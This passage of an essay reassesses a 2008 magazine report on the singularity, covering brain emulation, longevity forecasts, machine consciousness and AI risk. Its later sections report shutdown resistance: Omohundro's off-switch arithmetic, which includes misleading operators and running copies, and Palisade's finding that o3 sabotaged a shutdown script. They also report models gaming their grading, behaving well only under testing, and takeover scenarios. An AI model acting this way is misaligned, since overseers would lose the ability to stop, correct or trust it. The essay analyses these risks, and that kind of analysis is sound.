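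A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as that fly, and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the *C. elegans* map cost $16,500 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $1.4 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output. AI has already lowered the cost per neuron, but that cost would still have to fall enormously.

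### A map is not an emulation

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a digital brain. "We've uploaded a fruit fly," its chief executive wrote. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains what the company had built. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in a simplified model of the fly's brain. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then converts the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". Separate software, already trained to walk and groom, moves the body, and the cycle repeats.

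In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The essay points out that a simple script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The brain model was more impressive, but the video did not test it. A 2024 version had correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain sensations, so wiring alone carries a lot of information.

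Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until it walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A walking virtual fly is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that his company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

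Models based on the worm's wiring now reproduce specific behaviours, which is more than Koch and Tononi could report in 2008, but they fall well short of everything a worm does. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how each type of cell responds to its inputs or how neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through the brain, change those responses. Measurements of activity in a living brain, Rubin's live traffic, would help, but they are still incomplete even for the worm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal.

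Some of this detail may not matter. A commenter on the Eon essay noted that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and expected large brains to be at least as robust. Another replied that a minute amount of LSD changes a person's whole experience because it pushes many synapses in the same direction. Random errors in an emulation might cancel out, but a mistake about how one kind of receptor works would affect many synapses in the same way.

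In Scientific American's *Largest Brain Wiring Diagram to Date Is Published*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung noted that experience alters the brains of mice and humans more than those of worms and flies. A biologist can learn a lot about flies from one typical fly, but an upload meant to let a person survive must also capture the details that make that person's brain different from everyone else's. A general model of the human brain would lack those details.

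### Living longer

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045. He expects people who look after themselves to reach "longevity escape velocity" by the early 2030s, after which each year of medical progress would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy.

There is no sign yet of people living indefinitely. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 78 years in 2008 to 79 in 2024. A 2024 study led by S. Jay Olshansky found that gains had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. The oldest person on record is still Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122. Kurzweil expects AI to change the trend, and it may well speed up the search for treatments. But the treatments must still pass trials in people, and researchers would have to follow patients for decades to learn whether a drug had extended their lives by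 that much.

### Dates that save the forecaster

Zorpette objected "most of all" to believers who choose dates early enough to save themselves. Wanting a forecast to be true doesn't make it wrong, since a patient who longs for a cure within two years may still get it in time. But the wish can influence which date a forecaster picks when the evidence allows many. If anything from 2040 to 2140 is defensible, someone afraid of dying has a reason to settle on 2040, so the forecast needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on the forecaster's judgement. Jones made this more careful version of the argument in the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, where he wrote that telling potential donors that science will halt ageing in time to save them is such an obvious appeal to emotion that it needs strong evidence.

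Kurzweil's dates fit the pattern. He was born in 1948, so he would reach escape velocity in his early eighties. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of MIT compared the dates enthusiasts had set for uploading with the years they would turn 70 and found that they matched, though her sample was small.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the same pattern in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They compared each predicted date with the forecaster's estimated life expectancy. If people were choosing dates just in time to save themselves, the predictions should have fallen close to the end of their expected lives, but they did not. Instead, over a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Zorpette's charge therefore does not hold for AI forecasters as a group. The result is weaker evidence about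 predictions of uploading and life extension, where the forecaster's own survival is at stake.

AI companies also have a strong financial motive to exaggerate. Yet Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events and had no such stake, were among those who underestimated progress the most. Dismissing the company leaders because of their motives would have led to a worse forecast.

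### Extending the curve

Nordmann criticized the method used to predict the dates. He accepted Moore's Law as a record of the past, but objected to extending it indefinitely and then applying the same curve to biology, medicine and the mind. Vinge replied in the same issue that forecasting directly from trends risks embarrassment, but he thought the growth of computing at least made a singularity possible.

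Extrapolation turned out to be too cautious for computing and AI. In March 2025 Todd projected existing trends to the end of 2026, and he now reports that his numbers were too low. Many people had accused him of falling for the hype of AI company chiefs, but when he reread his article he concluded that he had underestimated the rate of progress.

Nordmann's example was the brain–computer interface. People could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006, which is five letters at eight bits each. Conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, or about 7,200 bits. If the speed had kept rising twentyfold every four years, it would have passed speech in about 2013. Enthusiasts predicted this for 2020, and Nordmann was right to doubt them. In 2021 a paralysed man with a brain implant wrote 90 characters a minute, or 720 bits, by imagining handwriting.

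His reason for doubting them has held up less well. Nordmann thought that sending bits would always take tedious concentration unless scientists learned far more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes. In 2023, people with implants in studies by two California teams communicated at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation, just by trying to speak. A deep network had learned from examples which signals went with which sounds, so the researchers didn't first have to work out how the brain encodes speech.

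In medicine, Nordmann was mostly right. He predicted that many more cheap measurements would not transform health, because doctors already had more data than they could use. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $3 million at the start of 2008 to about $500 in 2022, faster than Moore's Law, while American life expectancy barely moved. But he went too far when he wrote that deaths from cancer continued "practically unabated". The age-adjusted US cancer death rate had been falling since 1991 and is now about a third lower, though this progress has been steady rather than exponential.

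Jim Fruchterman, a technologist who answered the magazine's 2008 survey, observed that futurists are much better at projecting simple measures such as Moore's Law than changes in human life. Projections of even a simple measure can mislead, because they depend on the starting point. From the worm in 1986 to the male fly in 2026, the number of neurons in the largest map doubled about every 4.4 years, and at that rate the first human connectome would appear around 2110. Starting from the 25,000-neuron map of 2020 gives a doubling time of 2.2 years and a date in the late 2060s. Kurzweil would be about 120 by then, and uploading would require an emulation as well as the map.

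## Whether the danger depends on conscious machines

Anyone who uploads a mind hopes to wake up inside the computer, so uploading is worthless unless machines can be conscious. It is much less clear that the danger from machines depends on consciousness. Zorpette called conscious machines central to every version of the singularity, and mentioned machines that prey on people only as a science fiction scenario. If a machine must be conscious to be dangerous, the danger is as remote as machine consciousness.

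### A robbery in a liquor store

Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a short description. The picture might be a still from the film *Repo Man* in which a man points a gun at another man in front of shelves of bottles. A conscious machine should recognise a robbery in a liquor store, say what is missing from the scene, such as a getaway car, and explain why one man has his hands up. To count as being as conscious as a person, it would have to do this so well with every possible picture that a human judge could not tell its answers from a person's.

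Koch and Tononi arrived at this task by elimination. Dreamers are conscious although they are almost cut off from the world. H.M., a patient who could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, was conscious too. They concluded that consciousness does not need emotion, attention, language or self-reflection either. They thought it does need a single system that can tell one experience apart from an enormous number of others. A description that singles out one scene from all other possible scenes seemed to them good evidence of such a system.

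"No machine or program comes close to pulling off such a feat today," they wrote. They thought a program would miss the danger unless someone had explicitly programmed it to treat a gun and a terrified customer as signs of a robbery, and that even then a boy with a toy pistol might set off a false alarm. In March 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's answer to a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving taxi. The model explained what was odd about the picture, although nobody had written a rule about ironing. Leading models that accept images now easily handle the robbery, the missing car and the toy pistol.

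They still fail the strict version, because they make some mistakes that people don't, which a practised judge can find. But the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, raises a problem with strict tests of this kind. He was writing about Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He argues that experts with enough time will always find some difference between two systems that work differently, so the strictest test would be unfair even to a visiting alien. Clever mimics can pass an easier test, and he sees no reason to think any level in between reliably detects consciousness.

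### Phi

Koch and Tononi's own theory gives another reason to distrust their test. Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's physical parts form one causal whole. They illustrated it with an idealised one-megapixel camera whose light sensors each register only light or dark. Its chip has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, enough to give every frame of every film anyone could make its own state. But the sensors work independently, so cutting the chip into pieces would not change what they record, whereas cutting the connections in the conscious parts of a brain would be disastrous. The theory's measure, phi, is the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately.

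Two switches are enough to show how phi is calculated. If each switch keeps its position from one moment to the next, the pair's present state reveals its previous state, which is 2 bits of information. But each switch also reveals its own previous position, which is 1 bit apiece, so the pair provides no more information than the switches do separately, and phi is 0. If the switches are instead wired so that each takes the other's previous position, the pair still reveals 2 bits about its past, but neither switch alone reveals its own previous position. All the information then depends on the connection, so phi, as Tononi defined it in 2008, is 2 bits.

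Tononi accepted that by this measure any physical system with some integrated information has some experience, even a single light sensor, which has a phi of 1 bit. He also cited evidence from the cerebellum, which has more neurons than any other part of the brain, though damage to it barely affects consciousness. He attributed this to its small modules, which hardly interact and so keep phi low.

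In IIT, phi depends on physical connections, so two machines can behave identically and still differ in consciousness. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example from Tononi and Koch, in which a simple system has some phi and a larger one does the same job with none. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, extended the point to computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They compared networks of simple on-off units with a basic computer that simulated them perfectly. The computer behaved as the networks did, but according to IIT it did not have the same experience, whatever it was simulating. A computer's circuits stay the same when its program changes, and under IIT they divide into many small parts, each with little phi.

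On this view, a computer could pass the liquor-store test without seeing anything. An upload that simulated every neuron in a person's brain could perhaps pass for that person while having none of their experience. Koch seems to have changed his mind about this, because in a sidebar to the 2008 essay he thought that computers built from ordinary logic gates would probably be enough to reproduce consciousness. IIT still allows for conscious machines, but they would need different hardware, with far more feedback among the parts.

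### If behaviour is not enough

Functionalists reject IIT's conclusion. They think a state is pain because injury causes it and it leads to avoidance, complaint and calls to the doctor. As Schwitzgebel explains, they point out that octopuses seem to feel pain with nervous systems very unlike ours, and that most people would believe an alien was in pain if it cried out and protected a wound, even if its mind ran on hydraulics.

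They also imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking normally and report no loss of experience. Schwitzgebel is unconvinced, because the chips would produce the same reports even if the experience were gone. He adds that neurons respond to so many chemical and physical details that perhaps only another neuron could replace one exactly.

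In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used a similar idea against IIT. If two systems answer every question the same way, including questions about what they are experiencing, no experiment that relies on their answers can confirm that only one of them is conscious. This seems to be a real weakness of IIT, because its conclusions about computers rest almost entirely on its starting assumptions about experience.

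In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth considers a different possibility, that consciousness requires a living body. Schwitzgebel replies that a solar-powered robot might repair its own shell and build its own spare parts, and that nobody has properly explained why only living things could have experiences.

Experts disagree widely about machine consciousness. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers that Schwitzgebel cites, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. Schwitzgebel concludes that companies will build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute before anyone can settle the question.

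Some companies have begun to act on the uncertainty. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued the same month that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people would start campaigning for the systems' rights. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that treats their moral status as an open question.

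Real or apparent consciousness could still affect safety by weakening human control over machines. Schwitzgebel writes that richly conscious AI systems would deserve rights, including the right to develop free from human control and perhaps against human interests. In 2008 Brooks dreamed of building a robot that people would feel bad about switching off. If people felt that way about a dangerous machine, they might hesitate to stop it, even if it was not conscious.

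### Danger without feelings

The case for worrying about unconscious machines was already in print when the special report came out. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented at a conference in March 2008. He argued that a capable system with almost any goal will tend to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, unless its designers take special care. Even a robot built only to play chess would do so, because it can't win games while it is off and can win more with extra computing power.

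Simple arithmetic can lead a machine to disable its off switch, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose a machine earns one point for every day it works over the next 100 days, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off after the first day. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is about 70. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, its expected score is 99. A program that picks the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch. The designers could deduct points for that, but they would also have to think of every other way the machine could avoid being stopped, such as misleading the operators or running a copy elsewhere.

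A harmless-sounding goal can be enough to make a machine dangerous. In his online comment on the magazine's chart of believers and sceptics, Bostrom considered a machine designed only to answer people's questions as correctly and informatively as possible. He wrote that it could turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to improve its answers.

The chart included Bostrom, who had been writing about such dangers for years. But it gave as his central argument that we would one day be "kicking ourselves" for not having brought the singularity about sooner, so a reader would have thought he wanted to hasten it. Bostrom said he did not endorse this argument.

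Omohundro's argument is about an ideal planner, and real models are far from ideal. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before it had finished. Palisade instructed the model to allow the shutdown, but in 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the script. Training that rewarded finishing tasks may have produced this behavior without any long-term planning by the model. Either way, the result did not depend on whether o3 was conscious.

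### What the contributors said about danger

Vinge took the possibility of sudden change most seriously. In the passage that Gizmodo quoted, he imagined researchers trying variations of a theory until one experiment worked and transformed the world within hours. He thought this possible for two reasons. Malicious software can spread extremely fast, as the Slammer worm did in 2003 when it infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. And early humans could change things far more quickly than other animals could, so machines that surpassed people by as much might leave them behind. His notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) had described a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours as "a Very Bad Thing".

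The worm is weak support. It spread quickly because it was tiny and thousands of computers had the same flaw. Copying a program is also much easier than inventing a better one. The comparison with animals is stronger, though humans took many thousands of years to overtake them.

Brooks did not expect machines to take over, because people would be turning into mixtures of biology and technology, leaving no separate "us" to take over from. People have not merged with their machines so far. Brain implants let paralysed people communicate, but they do not keep anyone a step ahead of a language model. Brooks later offered a better reason for calm, which the security expert Schneier (2023) quoted with approval in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. Brooks wrote that long before any machine is both very intelligent and hostile, there will be less intelligent belligerent ones, and before those "the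 really grumpy machines". The shutdown tests suggest that he was right about early warnings. But companies may not heed them, and a system that had learned to behave well during tests would give less warning.

Hanson accepted that machines might be conscious, selfish and even malevolent, but thought that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. He argued that wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups. Tall and short people, by contrast, trade, marry and never fight as groups. The robots he imagined were copies of human brains, so they would gossip and fall in love as people do. His argument is much weaker for a machine that has no human nature and pursues a badly chosen goal. Even in Hanson's scenario, wages might fall too low for most people to live on. They would then depend on their property, and on the machines continuing to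 respect their right to it.

Months after the report, Hanson debated the subject at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had spent years on how to make AI safe. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued over how likely a sudden takeoff was and whether anyone needed a theory of how to make such a machine friendly. Their debate was much closer to today's debate about AI than anything in the magazine was.

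### From 2008 to 2026

The experts the magazine consulted were more worried in 2023 than in 2017. In 2017 it surveyed technologists about conscious machines, and the blog Afflictor noticed that none of them thought AI had a good chance of wiping people out. In 2023 the magazine published a scorecard of 22 experts' views. According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, eight thought that large language models could lead to AGI, and four thought that AGI could lead to doomsday.

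Four out of 22 is a small minority, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In October 2023 Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many researchers who would not predict a catastrophe still thought one was far too likely.

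Hofstadter, who had thought the singularity was centuries away, changed his mind more than anyone else in the 2008 report. In a 2023 interview he said recent progress in AI terrified him and that he thought about it practically all the time.

By September 2026 Anthropic researchers were publicly warning that rogue AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of the probability of catastrophe, including 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 10–20% from Hinton. Another researcher put the figure at 99.99%. Hinton said that anyone giving such figures was "just making a wild guess", and the spread in the estimates supports him.

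In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the speech in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Neither warning depends on AI being conscious, though Hinton may believe that it is.

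Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made perhaps the best case against such fears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that companies will try a system on less important jobs before trusting it with critical ones, and that a machine that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail at those jobs first. They also argue that a model's goals don't have to be perfect, because people can restrict its access, monitor it and keep ways of shutting it down, as they do with other dangerous technology.

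Christiano's concern directly answers the argument about trials, because a model that learns to game its grading may do well in a trial for the wrong reasons. The argument about controls is stronger. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause a loss of control and would first have to get much better at long-term planning and evading oversight. Machines also still struggle with physical tasks such as folding towels, so they would need people to run their power stations. But controls work only while companies keep them in place, and competition gives companies a reason to relax them. Three years seems short for all of this to go wrong, but people who expected slow AI progress have often been wrong.

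### Machines building machines

AI companies now use AI heavily to develop its successors, so it is possible to check how far the cycle of machines designing better machines has gone. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

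AI can write a lot of code without speeding up the rest of a researcher's work. If writing code takes 40% of the researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the remaining work still takes 60% of the original time, so the researcher finishes only about 1.7 times as fast. Waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next then limit the researcher's speed.

Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if each advance is harder than the last, because a lab may then need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Or things may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, since the lab had released more models by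 then. Neither statement describes progress anywhere near as fast as Vinge's few hours.

The wider economy shows even less sign of a takeoff. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Hanson forecast a doubling every week to month, which was a little fast even by his own figures. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by the earlier 60-fold and 250-fold speed-ups gives about three months and three weeks, respectively.

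This does not refute Hanson, who expected the jump only once machines could do most important mental work. He compared the jobs that machines do best to a rising sea, and expected the economy to take off when the water reached a wide plateau of human jobs and flooded them at about the same time. He expected such a plateau because copied brains would have roughly the same mix of abilities as people. Language models have a different mix, so machines now do parts of mathematics better than people, while people still do much simpler manual jobs better. Growth may therefore pick up more gradually than Hanson imagined.

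### The rapture of the geeks

Other writers besides Zorpette compared the singularity to religion. Horgan called it a religious vision in the same issue, and Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity* said that "snarky unbelievers" call it the "Rapture of the Geeks". Horgan later introduced the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by citing Yudkowsky's beliefs and a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people believing preposterous things.

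Religious language is still common in arguments about AI, but it no longer comes only from sceptics. KurzweilAI's list of speakers for the 2008 Singularity Summit included both the investor Peter Thiel and Yudkowsky. In 2025 Thiel gave private lectures on the Antichrist, whom he imagined as someone who wants to stop science. The Washington Post reported that he named Yudkowsky as an example of such a person.

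The comparison can help explain why people find an idea attractive, and it fits the hope of living forever in a computer quite well. It fits the warnings less well, because most of the people who give them do not expect to be saved. It also cannot show that a forecast is false. Anyone who doubts that a machine would interfere with its off switch can test this by giving a machine access to one. Zorpette does not seem to have published a later verdict on the singularity.
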